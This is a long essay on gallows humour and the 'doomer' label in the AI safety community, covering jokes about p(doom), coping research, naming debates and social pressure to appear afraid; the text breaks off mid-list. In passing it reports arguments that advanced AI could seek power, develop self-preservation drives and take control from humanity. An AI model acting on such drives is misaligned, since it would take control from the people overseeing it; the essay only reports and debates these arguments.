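In his 1927 essay "Humour", Sigmund Freud described how a joke might relieve fear. His example is a criminal on his way to the gallows on a Monday, who remarks that the week is beginning nicely. The onlookers expect him to be terrified and prepare to feel pity or horror. When he shows no terror, they don't need those feelings, and Freud thought the emotional effort they save becomes pleasure. The condemned man benefits too. Freud believed that our superego, a usually strict inner parent, is kind in humour and tells the frightened self that this dangerous-looking world is a game for children, just worth a joke.

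One reader of Alexander's satire wrote that its joke about the book title might have done more to reduce their anxiety about AI than anything else they had read online lately. Yudkowsky and Soares's title is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superhuman AI. Alexander's version removes the condition and leaves the ordinary fact that people are mortal. The joke thus groups death by AI with the deaths people already know how to live with. The comfort depends on ignoring the difference between everyone dying eventually and everyone dying at once with no descendants. Another reader, however, found the whole instalment "a bit too glib and depressing".

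Freud's kind parent also puts distance between a person and the threat, because the joker looks at their own situation from above. A commenter on "Dying with whimsy" described doing this after AI had upended their view of the world. Sometimes the situation seemed so absurd that all they could do was laugh, shrug and go back to what they were doing, which they considered healthy. The shoggoth creates distance differently, because a monster with a smiley face is easier to think about than an alien mind whose intentions nobody can check. At Grace's dinner party, Crowley had just set out the case for worry in two careful steps when he read out Snoop Dogg's profane reaction to AI. He laughed and admitted that the rapper had captured the feeling much better.

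The classic source on how jokes affect a group is "Gallows Humor", a 1942 article by the sociologist Antonin Obrdlik. He had lived in Czechoslovakia under the German occupation, and he described how people who were unsure of their lives and property passed round jokes about their oppressors. He thought the jokes strengthened the resistance and wore down the occupiers' morale. He even took an end to the joking as a sign that a people had either become indifferent or lost the will to resist. He relied on his own observations, had no comparison group, and was on the side of the people he was describing.

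The comments under Alexander's satire suggest a similar bond, with less at stake. One reader laughed all the way through but knew nobody who would understand the jokes, and wished they lived somewhere they could share them in person. A stay-at-home mother far from the coasts replied that none of her friends knew about any of this either, and wondered why she did. A man who works from home in Appalachia tried to count the layers of context he would have to explain before anyone he knew would laugh at one pun. The jokes seem to give these people some of the company they would have if they lived at a hub.

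People who lack this context can't follow the jokes. One regular reader said that this was the first instalment with jokes they had needed to look up, and felt they were falling behind the Bay Area. Someone proposed a website to explain the references, and others supplied lists of them. These fans could look things up, but a newcomer at a party has to respond at once. Levin writes that when people asked a second time for her probability of "doom", she realised she couldn't avoid answering. She hadn't settled whether the word meant extinction, mass unemployment or an economic crisis, but she said about 20.

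Obrdlik's account fits AI safety less well in terms of who or what the jokes target. Czechs under occupation knew who the enemy was and took a risk by mocking him. Doomers fear something that does not yet exist and so cannot be demoralised, and many of the people making the jokes work for the companies trying to build it. Michael Nielsen, a quantum-computing expert who often attended such gatherings, told an audience in 2023 about a senior person at a well-known AI startup who put p(doom) at 50 per cent. Asked how they could go on building AI, the person replied, "In the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car." Marantz, who reports the story, treats the answer as candour, but it may also have been a joke, and it would be hard to tell which.

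That ambiguity lets people make a claim without having to defend it. Whoever sent the paperclips accused OpenAI of risking human extinction, but could have called it a prank if challenged. The shoggoth drawing implies that training makes an AI polite on the surface and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers study and dispute that claim, but people rarely write rebuttals to cartoons. The title "Dying with whimsy" suggests that death is almost certain, although its author gives even odds. One commenter worried that talking about doom this way was counterproductive, because the advice to make the next few years the best ones depends on the prediction of doom.

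In 2023 Alexander published a gloomy, half-mystical essay about San Francisco before dawn. Near the end he says it is an urban legend that if you inscribe every word ever written on a piece of glass, the glass will come to life and kill you. The glass is a silicon chip and the words are a language model's training data. According to one reader, people could have dismissed a solemn essay as science fiction, but because the joke made them laugh, they had no reason to reject the idea and it stayed with them.

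Communication researchers have found some support for this. Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007), in *All Joking Aside*, had students read humorous and serious messages about social issues. The students mentally argued less with the humorous ones, as Alexander's reader would expect. But they were also more likely to dismiss them as jokes that had no bearing on what they should believe, and on the whole the humour didn't make the messages more persuasive. So joking may make a sceptic less likely to argue with a claim without making them take it seriously.

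### Whether joking helps the joker

Nobody seems to have measured distress among people in AI safety before and after they joked about extinction, so the evidence on coping comes from other groups. The strongest studies are experiments, which can show cause and effect, but only over a few minutes.

*Humour as Emotion Regulation* (Samson and Gross, 2012) reports two experiments with about 40 people each. Participants looked at unpleasant photographs and rated how they felt afterwards. For some photographs they simply looked. For others they had to make up a joke, either a good-natured one about the absurdity of life or a mean-spirited one that mocked or looked down on the people pictured. Both kinds of joke left them feeling better than just looking did, and good-natured jokes did more to reduce bad feelings and raise good ones. Because the researchers decided when people joked and in what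 way, the jokes probably caused the difference. But the participants were looking at strangers' misfortunes in a laboratory, and nobody checked how they felt a month later.

Jokes may help partly by distracting people. In *Finding Comfort in a Joke*, Strick and colleagues (2009) showed people upsetting pictures followed by something funny or by something equally pleasant that wasn't funny. The funny material reduced bad feelings more, and in a follow-up it took up more of people's attention. If jokes work mainly by distracting people, the relief could fade once the joke is over. That would matter more to someone who expects a catastrophe and will think of it again the next morning than to someone who has seen an upsetting photograph.

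Surveys cover longer periods but can't show what causes what. *A Joke a Day Keeps the Doctor Away?* (Schneider, Voracek and Tran, 2018) combined 37 studies with more than 12,000 participants. The studies sorted people's humour into four styles and compared each with self-esteem, life satisfaction, optimism and depression.

| Style | What the person does | Association with mental health |
|---|---|---|
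| Self-enhancing | Stays amused by life, even alone and under stress | Better |
| Affiliative | Jokes to entertain others and put them at ease | Better |
| Aggressive | Ridicules or teases others | Roughly none overall |
| Self-defeating | Makes themselves the butt of the joke to win approval | Worse |

The associations were small to medium. A correlation of 0.3, which psychologists usually call medium, means that one measure accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other (0.3² = 0.09). The direction of causation is also uncertain, because cheerful people may find it easier to stay amused under stress, and depressed people may be quicker to make fun of themselves.

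If the pattern held in AI safety, the humour in "Dying with whimsy" would be healthy and sending the paperclips would be neutral. But the questionnaires cover how people usually joke but not the subjects of their jokes. A person can joke about extinction in any of the four styles, and one joke can belong to several, as when Diana's remark about the Tesla both teased Kevin and entertained the company.

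Studies of people whose work exposes them to death and cruelty come closer to gallows humour, and their findings are less encouraging. Craun and Bourke (2014), in *The Use of Humor to Cope with Secondary Traumatic Stress*, surveyed 508 people who investigate crimes against children on the internet. Those who used more light-hearted humour tended to have fewer symptoms of secondary traumatic stress, which comes from dealing with other people's trauma, while those who used more gallows humour tended to have more. Jokes at the expense of victims were especially strongly linked to distress. A single survey can't show whether the jokes did harm or whether the investigators who were suffering most turned to the darkest ones.

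Other surveys of people in stressful jobs had more favourable results for humour in general. In *Is Humor the Best Medicine?*, Sliter, Kale and Yuan (2014) studied fewer than 200 American firefighters and found that traumatic calls were less strongly associated with burnout and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among those who used humour to cope. Canestrari and colleagues (2021) surveyed several hundred Italian healthcare workers during the first wave of Covid-19 and found that those who coped with humour felt less stress. Neither team isolated jokes about death, and both relied on self-reports, so their measures of coping through humour may also have captured whether people felt they were coping at all.

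Applying any of this to AI raises a further problem. A firefighter's fear is useful during the fire but not afterwards, so a joke that gets rid of it then does no harm. For people who believe the catastrophe is still ahead, fear may be a reason to change jobs, call a politician or recheck their reasoning, and a joke that removes it could make them less likely to do so. While the danger remains in dispute, they also can't tell whether a joke has calmed them to a sensible level of concern or below it.

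*The Rise and Fall of Humor* (McGraw, Williams and Warren, 2014) tracked how funny people found jokes about a disaster before and after it struck. About a thousand people, in separate groups over roughly three months, rated joke tweets written in the voice of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the north-eastern United States in October 2012. People found the tweets fairly funny just before the storm arrived, less funny once they had seen the damage, funniest about five weeks after the storm, and less funny again after that. The researchers' explanation was that a disaster has to be far enough away to feel safe but close enough to matter. They didn't measure whether the jokes helped people cope. Still, their result suggests that extinction may be easy to joke about now partly because it doesn't yet feel real.

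### Do the jokes make the danger sound unserious?

Critics inside these communities worry that joking lets people avoid acting. *The Company Man* (Tomás B., 2025), a satirical short story on LessWrong, presents an extreme case. The narrator improves the algorithms of a video app that he knows is addictive to small children, and he copes with the guilt by training himself to see everything with ironic detachment. He got the idea from a critic who condemned irony as an anaesthetic, which he took as a recommendation. He compares this detachment to a wetsuit, which keeps a diver warm with a layer of the same water that would kill him. His employer then promotes him to a project to build an AI that will train better AIs. He thinks the result will almost certainly kill everybody, but he finds this "a sort of amusing end" to the species and expects his shares to do well if it doesn't happen.

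The narrator is invented, so the story isn't evidence that anyone at an AI company thinks like this, though the answer Nielsen repeated about the house and car is uncomfortably close. Freud, who admired humour, saw the same danger. He listed humour with intoxication and madness among the mind's ways of escaping suffering, and admitted that the kindly superego is refusing to face reality and serving an illusion. The illusion does a condemned man no harm because there is nothing he can do, but a researcher with a 50 per cent p(doom) could resign.

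Jokes may also weaken the case for AI risk with outsiders. If people who say that AI could kill everyone ask about it as casually as they ask about the weather, a stranger could reasonably conclude that they don't mean it. The students in *All Joking Aside* were quick to dismiss a message once they decided it was only a joke, and readers of MIRI's April Fool's post had trouble telling which parts were serious.

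The usual defence is that people joke so that they can carry on. Freud called humour rebellious, not resigned, and Obrdlik thought that a people who had stopped joking were closer to giving up. At Grace's dinner, Crowley followed Snoop Dogg with a passage C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948 about the atomic bomb. Lewis hoped that if the bomb came it would find people working, teaching, bathing the children and playing darts, not "huddled together like frightened sheep". Grace's guests could hardly have been avoiding the subject, since they talked about it until midnight and several worked on it for a living. One commenter on "Dying with whimsy" said they had kept some whimsy and optimism while facing the danger soberly, and now felt able to achieve things. Another said that people can live whimsically and work to save the world.

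These replies show that people can joke and still work, but not that joking makes them work harder. Anyone it has lulled into doing nothing is unlikely to write in and say so. One of the doubtful commenters under the post wondered when a person should stop resisting and accept the situation. They thought the fear might be overblown, or something might really be able to stop the people responsible, in which case giving up would be cowardly and lazy.

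The effect of a joke probably depends a good deal on what the person does next. The commenter who laughs and shrugs might go back to alignment research, to a job that has nothing to do with AI, or to making models more capable. In the first case the joke has kept someone doing useful work, and in the second it has spared them some pointless misery. In the third it may have done what the narrator's wetsuit did. Based on the little evidence there is, good-natured jokes probably make people feel better for a while, and the critics' worry applies mainly to people who could do something about the danger but no longer want to after laughing.

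## Who is called a doomer, and who accepts the name?

People in AI safety coined "p(doom)", but "doomer" came from older arguments about other disasters. "Doomer" is now the usual short name for someone who worries that AI could cause human extinction. Opponents use it to mock, reporters use it because it is short enough for headlines, and some people with this worry use it among friends. These groups disagree about how worried a person must be to count as a doomer, which causes more trouble than the insult does.

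### From peak oil to AI

By 2008 people were using "doomer" on internet forums about peak oil, the theory that world oil production would soon reach a maximum and then decline. Members debated whether industrial society would collapse as fuel ran short, and some willingly accepted the name. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, ran a website encouraging readers to prepare for disaster by adapting their homes and to reconsider having children.

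A cartoon then brought the word to a much larger audience and gave it a different meaning. According to Know Your Meme, which documents internet jokes, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a picture of the "doomer" on 16 September 2018. He was a 23-year-old version of Wojak, a crudely drawn man whom internet users adapt to represent different types of people. He was very depressed, drank too much, had no hope of promotion and was at high risk of opioid addiction. Later versions wore a black beanie and smoked, and during the Covid-19 lockdowns people made him playlists of slowed-down post-punk. The name rhymes with "boomer", as in "OK boomer", which young people say to dismiss their elders.

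In arguments about climate change, a doomer is usually someone who thinks it is too late to act, and climate scientists who are themselves alarmed use the word as a criticism. So when people began to apply it to AI, it already suggested someone who was preparing for collapse or had given up. Few people in AI safety fit either description. Most want to prevent an AI disaster, and many are enthusiastic about every other kind of technology.

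### How worried is a doomer?

In discussions of AI, the word has at least three meanings, and each is open to a different kind of refutation.

| What a "doomer" believes | Who believes it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is plausible enough to justify costly precautions | Those who signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, including the heads of the main AI companies | Good reason to think the chance is negligible |
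| Extinction is likely | Yudkowsky and others at MIRI | Good reason to think survival is likelier |
| Extinction is certain and resistance is pointless | Few people in AI, more in arguments about climate | Any realistic way to survive |

A critic who uses one word for all three beliefs can refute the last and treat the others as refuted too. Suppose somebody puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and wants strict rules for AI companies. Showing that doom isn't inevitable doesn't answer them, because they already think survival is much more likely. But an audience that hears only that the doomers were wrong may dismiss the case for the rules as well.

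After OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", Obsolete reported. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent human-level AI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Both men were attacking a claim about timing, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor well known for his worries about AI, told Obsolete that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". One weak product also couldn't prove much about timing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the cautionary forecast "AI 2027", described the two posts as "deranged and/or dishonest", though he was open to criticism about timing himself because his forecast's title named a year.

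The ambiguity can also help people worried about AI. Someone can announce that everyone is going to die and, when challenged, fall back on the claim that extinction is possible, which is much easier to defend. In a LessWrong argument about what to call the other side, one participant insisted that the claim was only that AI poses an existential risk, and that disagreeing with this was pretty unreasonable. That fairly describes the signatories' view, but it leaves out the bleaker predictions that made "doomer" stick.

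### Amodei's definition

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei tells readers to avoid "doomerism". He means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers both false and self-fulfilling, and more generally "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. He writes that they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was bound to follow. In a footnote, he says optimists' prophecies of salvation are equally unhelpful. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

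Under the second half of this definition, which is about how people think, somebody could reach a p(doom) of 90 per cent by sober argument without being a doomer. But later in the essay Amodei says that many people who adopt doomerism also hold a technical view, that developers train AI systems on a huge variety of tasks, gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and so a capable enough system will learn to seek power and eventually take it from humanity. Amodei thinks this view treats a vague argument about incentives as proof and wrongly assumes an AI obsessed with one narrow goal. His use of the word therefore covers a style of thinking, a degree of certainty and a theory about how AI systems learn.

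Amodei then accepts a more moderate argument. AI systems already behave in strange ways that nobody intended, and as they become more capable and persistent, some of this behaviour could be catastrophic. He denies that this is inevitable, or that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable, but he calls it a real risk, which makes him a doomer in the weakest sense of the word.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Amodei's essay in a blog post, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, saying that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur, or at least to attack people instead of their arguments. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and partly on people who decided the warnings were overblown because nobody had died yet. He also found it ironic that the head of a company named Anthropic accused others of sounding religious or like science fiction,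 especially in an essay that opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. But he admitted that his own side had made mistakes, including the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

On the technical point, Zvi quoted Yudkowsky, who says that the number of goals makes no difference. In his view, an AI that pursues paperclips and staples is as dangerous as one that pursues only paperclips, and theorists talk about a single goal because it's easier to explain. If he is right, Amodei refuted an assumption that his opponents don't need. Zvi also quoted another critic, Harlan Stewart, who objected that Amodei never specifies whom he is criticising, so he can make worried people look like crazy weirdos and still deny having meant anyone in particular. Zvi and Stewart are both more worried than Amodei and were defending their own side, but Stewart's complaint is fair. If Amodei had quoted somebody, readers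 could have judged whether that person's thinking was quasi-religious.

### A belief or a membership

The LessWrong user Ruby makes the fullest case against the word "doomer", in a post listing reasons not to say it. The main reason is that the name turns a belief into a characteristic of the person who holds it. Somebody who says "given the evidence I've seen, I expect AI to go badly" has given a reason for the belief, and new evidence could change their mind. People tend to share the beliefs of those around them, so the worried and the unworried already form separate social groups, and naming the groups makes it easy to think that one's own is good and the other bad. Ruby had also begun to hear "Foomer" for the opposing camp. Ruby quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who thinks that arguments about politics and religion go nowhere because the subjects become part of people's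 identities, and who advises letting as few things as possible into one's own.

Ruby objects to the word "doomer" but doesn't mind being called a rationalist. The explanation given in the comments is that rationalists and effective altruists chose those names for themselves, and the names cover a broad outlook that people seldom change. How dangerous AI will be is a narrower question, on which new evidence keeps arriving and people ought to be able to change their minds often. Ruby also complains that outsiders chose the word "doomer", that they often mean it unkindly, and that nobody knows what it means. Ruby had assumed it meant a p(doom) above about 80 per cent, but a few people at a party gave several different definitions. The post recommends longer descriptions, such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about", and suggests their length may be an advantage because it discourages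 people from discussing each other instead of arguments.

Commenters disagreed about whether the word was hostile. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said that people used it quite commonly at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, often to refer to a real cluster of views and without meaning an insult. One commenter, who knew the word from Twitter as an insult, was surprised to hear that people said it in person. Ruby was not surprised, and explained that the post was meant for people who had picked the word up without wanting to mock anyone. Another commenter blamed Twitter itself for the tribalism and thought that changing one word would make a negligible difference. A third, harsher than Ruby, wrote that the purpose of such a label is to compress a whole argument into something small enough to ignore, and that anyone who uses it should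 be treated as unserious.

One commenter replied that the movement had only itself to blame for being called "doomers". The commenter said it used to call itself the AI safety community, but Yudkowsky had campaigned to abandon that name and his replacement had not caught on. The movement was also spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a major political programme, so people were bound to call it something. Somebody would object to "AI safety" because it now meant other people with another programme, and somebody would object to "doomers" because it was rude. The commenter chose "doomers" and promised to switch as soon as the movement agreed on a name of its own.

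This shows that people need a name for the political movement, but not that they need one for everybody with a high p(doom), and Ruby mainly objected to using one that broadly. Many people think extinction is plausible without belonging to any campaign, and critics who overlook this can treat scattered people as a single organisation. The writer Ben Landau-Taylor argued in Palladium magazine that slowing AI down to buy time was the only policy the AI doomers mostly agreed on. Readers on LessWrong protested that there was no single movement that could have agreed on a policy, and that several of the policy groups he meant weren't trying to slow AI down. Yet one of them summed up his article as saying that doomers were failing to prevent doom, then objected that "we're probably not wrong", using "we" for the doomers.

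### Other names

People have proposed many replacements. Yudkowsky suggested "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thought "AI safety" had come to include any respectable short-term topic that was easy to publish and fund. The name makes its aim too clear for anyone to apply it to anything else, but it is hard to say aloud and even harder to use in a grant application.

Ruby suggested "AI pessimist" for those who wanted a short term. But pessimists about AI disagree about what will go wrong. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, are pessimistic about its effects and harshly critical of people who predict extinction. "AI optimist" is no clearer. One commenter pointed out that it could describe someone who is hopeful about a treaty to prevent superhuman AI, or someone who expects AI to replace humanity and welcomes it.

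Nevin Freeman also looked for an alternative and settled on "AI prepper". A prepper stocks up to survive a collapse, so the name would bring back the link to the peak-oil forums, but it suits AI badly because supplies are no help against extinction. A 2026 documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, has another candidate in its subtitle. An apocaloptimist takes both the danger and the promise of AI seriously. The word is friendlier than "doomer" but no more exact, since somebody with a p(doom) of 5 per cent could use it as easily as somebody at 50.

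Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried for precision and proposed a scale.

| Name | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| AGI risk fractionalist | Below 2 per cent |
| AGI-wary | About 2 to 20 per cent |
| AGI-alarmed | About 20 to 80 per cent |
| AGI-grim | Above 80 per cent |

On Bensinger's four-category scale, Yudkowsky would be "grim". Geoffrey Hinton would be "wary" when he takes other people's opinions into account and "alarmed" when he goes by his own impression. Bensinger also suggested separate terms for people's views on whether and when to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever humans can), because two people with the same p(doom) may want different policies. His scale avoids most of the confusion around the word "doomer", but it has not caught on, perhaps because people who want a short insult or headline have no use for four categories.

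People worried about AI have had just as much trouble naming their opponents. In one LessWrong thread, participants looked for a word as short and catchy as "doomer" that implied the same degree of respect. They suggested "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders", "AI maniacs" and "Mary Sues", after the implausibly perfect heroines of amateur fiction. Someone proposed "deniers", as in climate change, but others replied that there was far less evidence on AI than on climate. One participant doubted that opponents would ever accept "denier" the way "we accept Doomer".

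### Who takes the name up

That remark conflicts with Ruby's impression that people who fit the description rarely use the word about themselves. Obsolete came closer to Ruby's view, reporting that many of the people in its article would rather call themselves AI safety advocates than doomsayers, although its headline called them doomers. Both impressions may be right, because someone can tolerate a nickname from friends in Berkeley and object to it from a White House official.

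Liron Shapira has built a brand on the word "doom". He hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*, on which he asks guests "What's Your P(Doom)?" and takes them through the "Doom Train", a series of arguments against doom. Guests can get off the train at any argument they accept. He writes both phrases with a trademark sign. In a 2026 episode he interviewed Sophie and Jess, two producers who had lost their jobs in Hollywood animation. Sophie said studios there were panicking about AI. Shapira asked them about marriage, children, and whether to save for retirement or max out their credit. Sophie expected deaths but thought humanity would survive, though she wanted "a dramatic ending" if everyone did die.

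Shapira's show partly avoids the problem that worries Ruby, because its brand is built around a question on which people disagree. His earlier guests include the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in an episode whose title includes the claim that p(doom) is low. But Shapira hosts a show about doom and links to a donation page and to PauseAI's American branch, so he would have something to lose if he decided that the danger had passed.

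### Does reclaiming a hostile word help?

Groups have sometimes adopted the insults used against them, as gay activists did with "queer". Galinsky and colleagues (2013) studied this in ten experiments in *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, volunteers thought of a slur for a group they belonged to. Half then recalled a time when their group had power, and the others a time when it had none. Those who recalled their group having power were more willing to apply the slur to themselves. A similar experiment found that the group's power mattered but the individual's did not.

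In other experiments in the series, people who used a slur about themselves felt more powerful afterwards, and observers saw them and their group as more powerful. People also judged the slur less negative. Neutral descriptions such as "woman" had none of these effects.

In *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2024) repeated part of this work with 158 gay men, mostly from Portugal, Britain and the United States. Each man recalled a time when he had used a homophobic word about himself, or when another gay man or a heterosexual man had used one about him. He then rated the word and his own feelings on a scale from 1 to 7.

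| Who used the word | How negative it felt | How powerful he felt |
|---|---|---|
| He did | 4.33 | 5.19 |
| Another gay man | 3.93 | 4.24 |
| A heterosexual man | 6.25 | 2.92 |

The word hurt much less when it came from inside the group, which fits the way people put up with the nickname at Constellation but not from Sacks. The men's sense of power accounted for almost half of the difference between using the word themselves and hearing it from a heterosexual man. But the men were remembering real occasions, and a friend's joke differs from a stranger's abuse in more than who is speaking. Bianchi and colleagues also mention scholars who doubt that a group can reclaim a slur before the group gains power in society.

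These findings apply only in part to "doomer". Unlike most slurs, it insults people for a belief, which they could give up, rather than for what they are. People worried about AI also vary widely in power. Some have won Nobel Prizes or run AI companies while others protest outside those companies, so it's hard to say what the finding about group power would predict. Where people already use "doomer" as a plain description, there is also less to reclaim.

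A more basic problem is that the psychologists tested whether a word hurt less, but not how people weighed evidence afterwards. Ruby considered that "doomer" might lose its sting, as "rats" did for rationalists, but still objected because it would remain a label. If Ruby is right about identity, reclaiming the word could make things worse, since people have less reason to leave a group they enjoy belonging to.

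### Does the label harden the belief?

If Ruby is right, people who see themselves as doomers will be slower to change their minds than equally worried people who don't. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The closest work is Field's (2025) survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field was concerned that arguments about AI risk were turning tribal and mentioned "doomer" as an example of the name-calling.

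Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, mostly from academics, with some from engineers in industry and about ten from safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

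The beliefs in these clusters can go together without tribal loyalty, because one belief can be a reason for another. If an AI is a tool without goals, it has no motive to resist being switched off, and if people can always switch it off, a catastrophe is less likely. Someone could reach all of these beliefs without ever meeting another person interested in AI. Jobs may also follow from beliefs, since worried people may choose to become safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had come through the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they may have learned the same arguments from the same people.

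The two sides also overlap. In the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views can sensibly be held together, but neither "doomer" nor its opposites describes people who hold both.

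Field found that less concerned respondents knew less about the ideas of AI safety. Only 21 per cent of the sample had more than a slight knowledge of instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. But the correlation between knowing this idea and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

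Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read and then asked for their views again. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that left out extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Field takes this as evidence that worldviews are robust and adds that people may be defensive, which is what Ruby would expect. But only 87 people got beyond this stage, or about 22 for each text, too few to detect a modest change. The texts took under five minutes to read, and many experts had probably seen the arguments before. The survey also could not show whether a label mattered, because it recorded people's opinions and jobs but not what they called themselves.

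Outside the survey, there is some evidence that worried people change their minds. Most of the people Obsolete interviewed in 2025 had lengthened their timelines, though their critics still called them doomers. None had stopped believing that the danger was real. They may have been right to keep that belief, since a delay doesn't mean that superhuman AI would be safe. We therefore can't tell from the interviews whether they kept it out of sound judgement or because it had become part of their identity.

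Pessimists about AI often say that it would be a huge relief to be wrong. Violet Hour, a user of the EA Forum, believes them up to a point. Violet Hour suggests that they would be glad to learn that a forecast had been reasonable when they made it but had failed to come true. They might be much less glad to learn that it had been unreasonable all along, because people who pride themselves on careful thinking find it more painful to admit a fault in their reasoning than a mistaken conclusion. Good news could also mean that their projects had been less worthwhile than they thought, or their community less effective. Changing the date of a forecast is easy by comparison. Someone replying to Violet Hour added that a pessimist's reputation or career may depend on the belief, so that they consciously hope to be wrong but emotionally want to be right.

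Pessimism can be a convenient belief, at least for somebody whose salary comes from an AI safety grant. A moderately high p(doom) may be the most convenient, since a figure near zero would make the job unnecessary and a figure near 100% would make it futile. Yudkowsky said he had worked hardest when survival looked like an even chance. The argument about convenience is speculation about motives in general, and it doesn't show whether a particular estimate is too high.

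Violet Hour cautioned that pessimists are not, in general, more likely to reason badly, and that there are plenty of incentives to reach rosier conclusions. The financial incentives for optimism are far larger than those for pessimism. Amodei, who runs an AI company, writes that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and that this makes it very hard to impose any restraint. An engineer whose shares depend on AI going well has as much reason to dislike bad news as a safety researcher has to dislike good news, and calling someone a "doomer" is a quick way for that engineer to avoid listening to them.

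## How worried are people expected to appear?

When people warn that AI may kill everyone, listeners judge their manner as well as their argument. Listeners doubt the sincerity of a speaker who sounds relaxed and the judgement of one who sounds desperate. People in AI safety judge one another the same way, so the same person can seem complacent to one colleague and hysterical to another.

### Managing a feeling

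Hochschild explained feeling rules most fully in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants and bill collectors. Airlines wanted attendants to be warm towards passengers, including rude ones. Hochschild called it surface acting when an attendant smiled without feeling friendly, and deep acting when the attendant pictured a rude passenger as a frightened child and came to feel some real sympathy. People manage their feelings in private life too, as when a bride notices she isn't happy on her wedding day and thinks she ought to be.

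In a comment under Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a LessWrong user said they had wondered why the risk of extinction didn't fill them with overwhelming sadness. They concluded that "there's no rule that says you should be sad if you aren't feeling sad", and added that even a recent widow shouldn't feel bad about not being sad. People seldom reject a rule that nobody holds, so some people probably do think they should feel sad.

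Airlines train and supervise their flight attendants, but in AI safety, explicit instructions like Yudkowsky's April 2022 advice to have any breakdown in private are unusual. Most expectations about fear have to be inferred from what people say when they feel guilty, complain about others or defend themselves. They are good witnesses to their own feelings, but they may be wrong about what other people expected of them.

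### Looking worried enough

In late 2022 a LessWrong user urged readers to stop living in terror of AI, and some commenters described pressure to be afraid. One had friends in the community who proclaimed the end of the world every time a new model came out. They seemed to be competing, each implying that being more worried than the others showed greater intelligence and a better eye for danger. The commenter thought the competition stopped only when someone made an absurd claim, such as that the world would end next month, and that even this limit was weakening.

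A contest like this can happen without anyone being dishonest. People in AI safety mostly believe that the public underrates the danger, so they see being more worried than the average person as a sign of understanding more. They are tempted to apply the same reasoning to each other, so somebody less worried than their friends at first seems not to have caught up, even though they may have the better argument. AE Studio's finding that alignment researchers overestimated their colleagues' urgency is consistent with this, though the survey couldn't show whether anybody was exaggerating.

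The commenter was also interpreting what friends had left unsaid, and a new model can be a good reason to revise a forecast. Other readers didn't recognise the description. One said their inner experience was not like that, "Not even a little", and that they still thought advanced AI was likely to wipe out humanity. A second reader agreed.

Some people put the pressure on themselves. Another commenter sometimes worried that they weren't frightened enough, and that this might mean they were lying to themselves about believing in the danger. They tried picturing the catastrophe, or a symbol of it, to see whether they felt any emotion or whether something seemed false. They felt something closer to calm, meditative sadness than to panic. They decided that this was fine, because AI wasn't threatening them on a timescale of minutes.

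The rationalist Anna Salamon described how worry about AI can spread to small pleasures. Over 12 years she had talked to perhaps a few hundred people who were coming to take superhuman AI seriously, and she guessed that the change was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. In one of her examples, someone who used to buy hot cocoa now and then starts to wonder whether they should never buy it, whether they should agonise each time, or whether buying it means they don't care. In another, a person is at the beach because it was on their to-do list, since a good effective altruist plans not to burn out.

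Outsiders can also pick up the expectation. A reader with a computer science degree, who had been trying to help with public persuasion, introduced themselves under Yudkowsky's post as somebody who, "perhaps rightly or wrongly, isn't frightened-enough yet". The word "yet" suggests that newcomers are supposed to become frightened enough in time.

Anybody can claim to be afraid, so people look for behaviour that is hard to fake, often whether someone saves for retirement. In August 2025 the Atlantic reported that Nate Soares of MIRI was putting no money into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Diana applied the same kind of test when she joked that Kevin couldn't really believe in his 60 per cent if he had just bought a Tesla. An economist who teaches a course at Smith College on future technology, including reasons to be pessimistic about AI, says his students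 ask why he doesn't devote himself to having fun. His best reply is that for a man of his age and wealth, a life of pleasure would look like something his students find "icky".

### "If you believed it, you would look terrified"

The students and Diana are using an informal version of a common argument against doomers. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. You say that AI will probably kill you and everyone you love.
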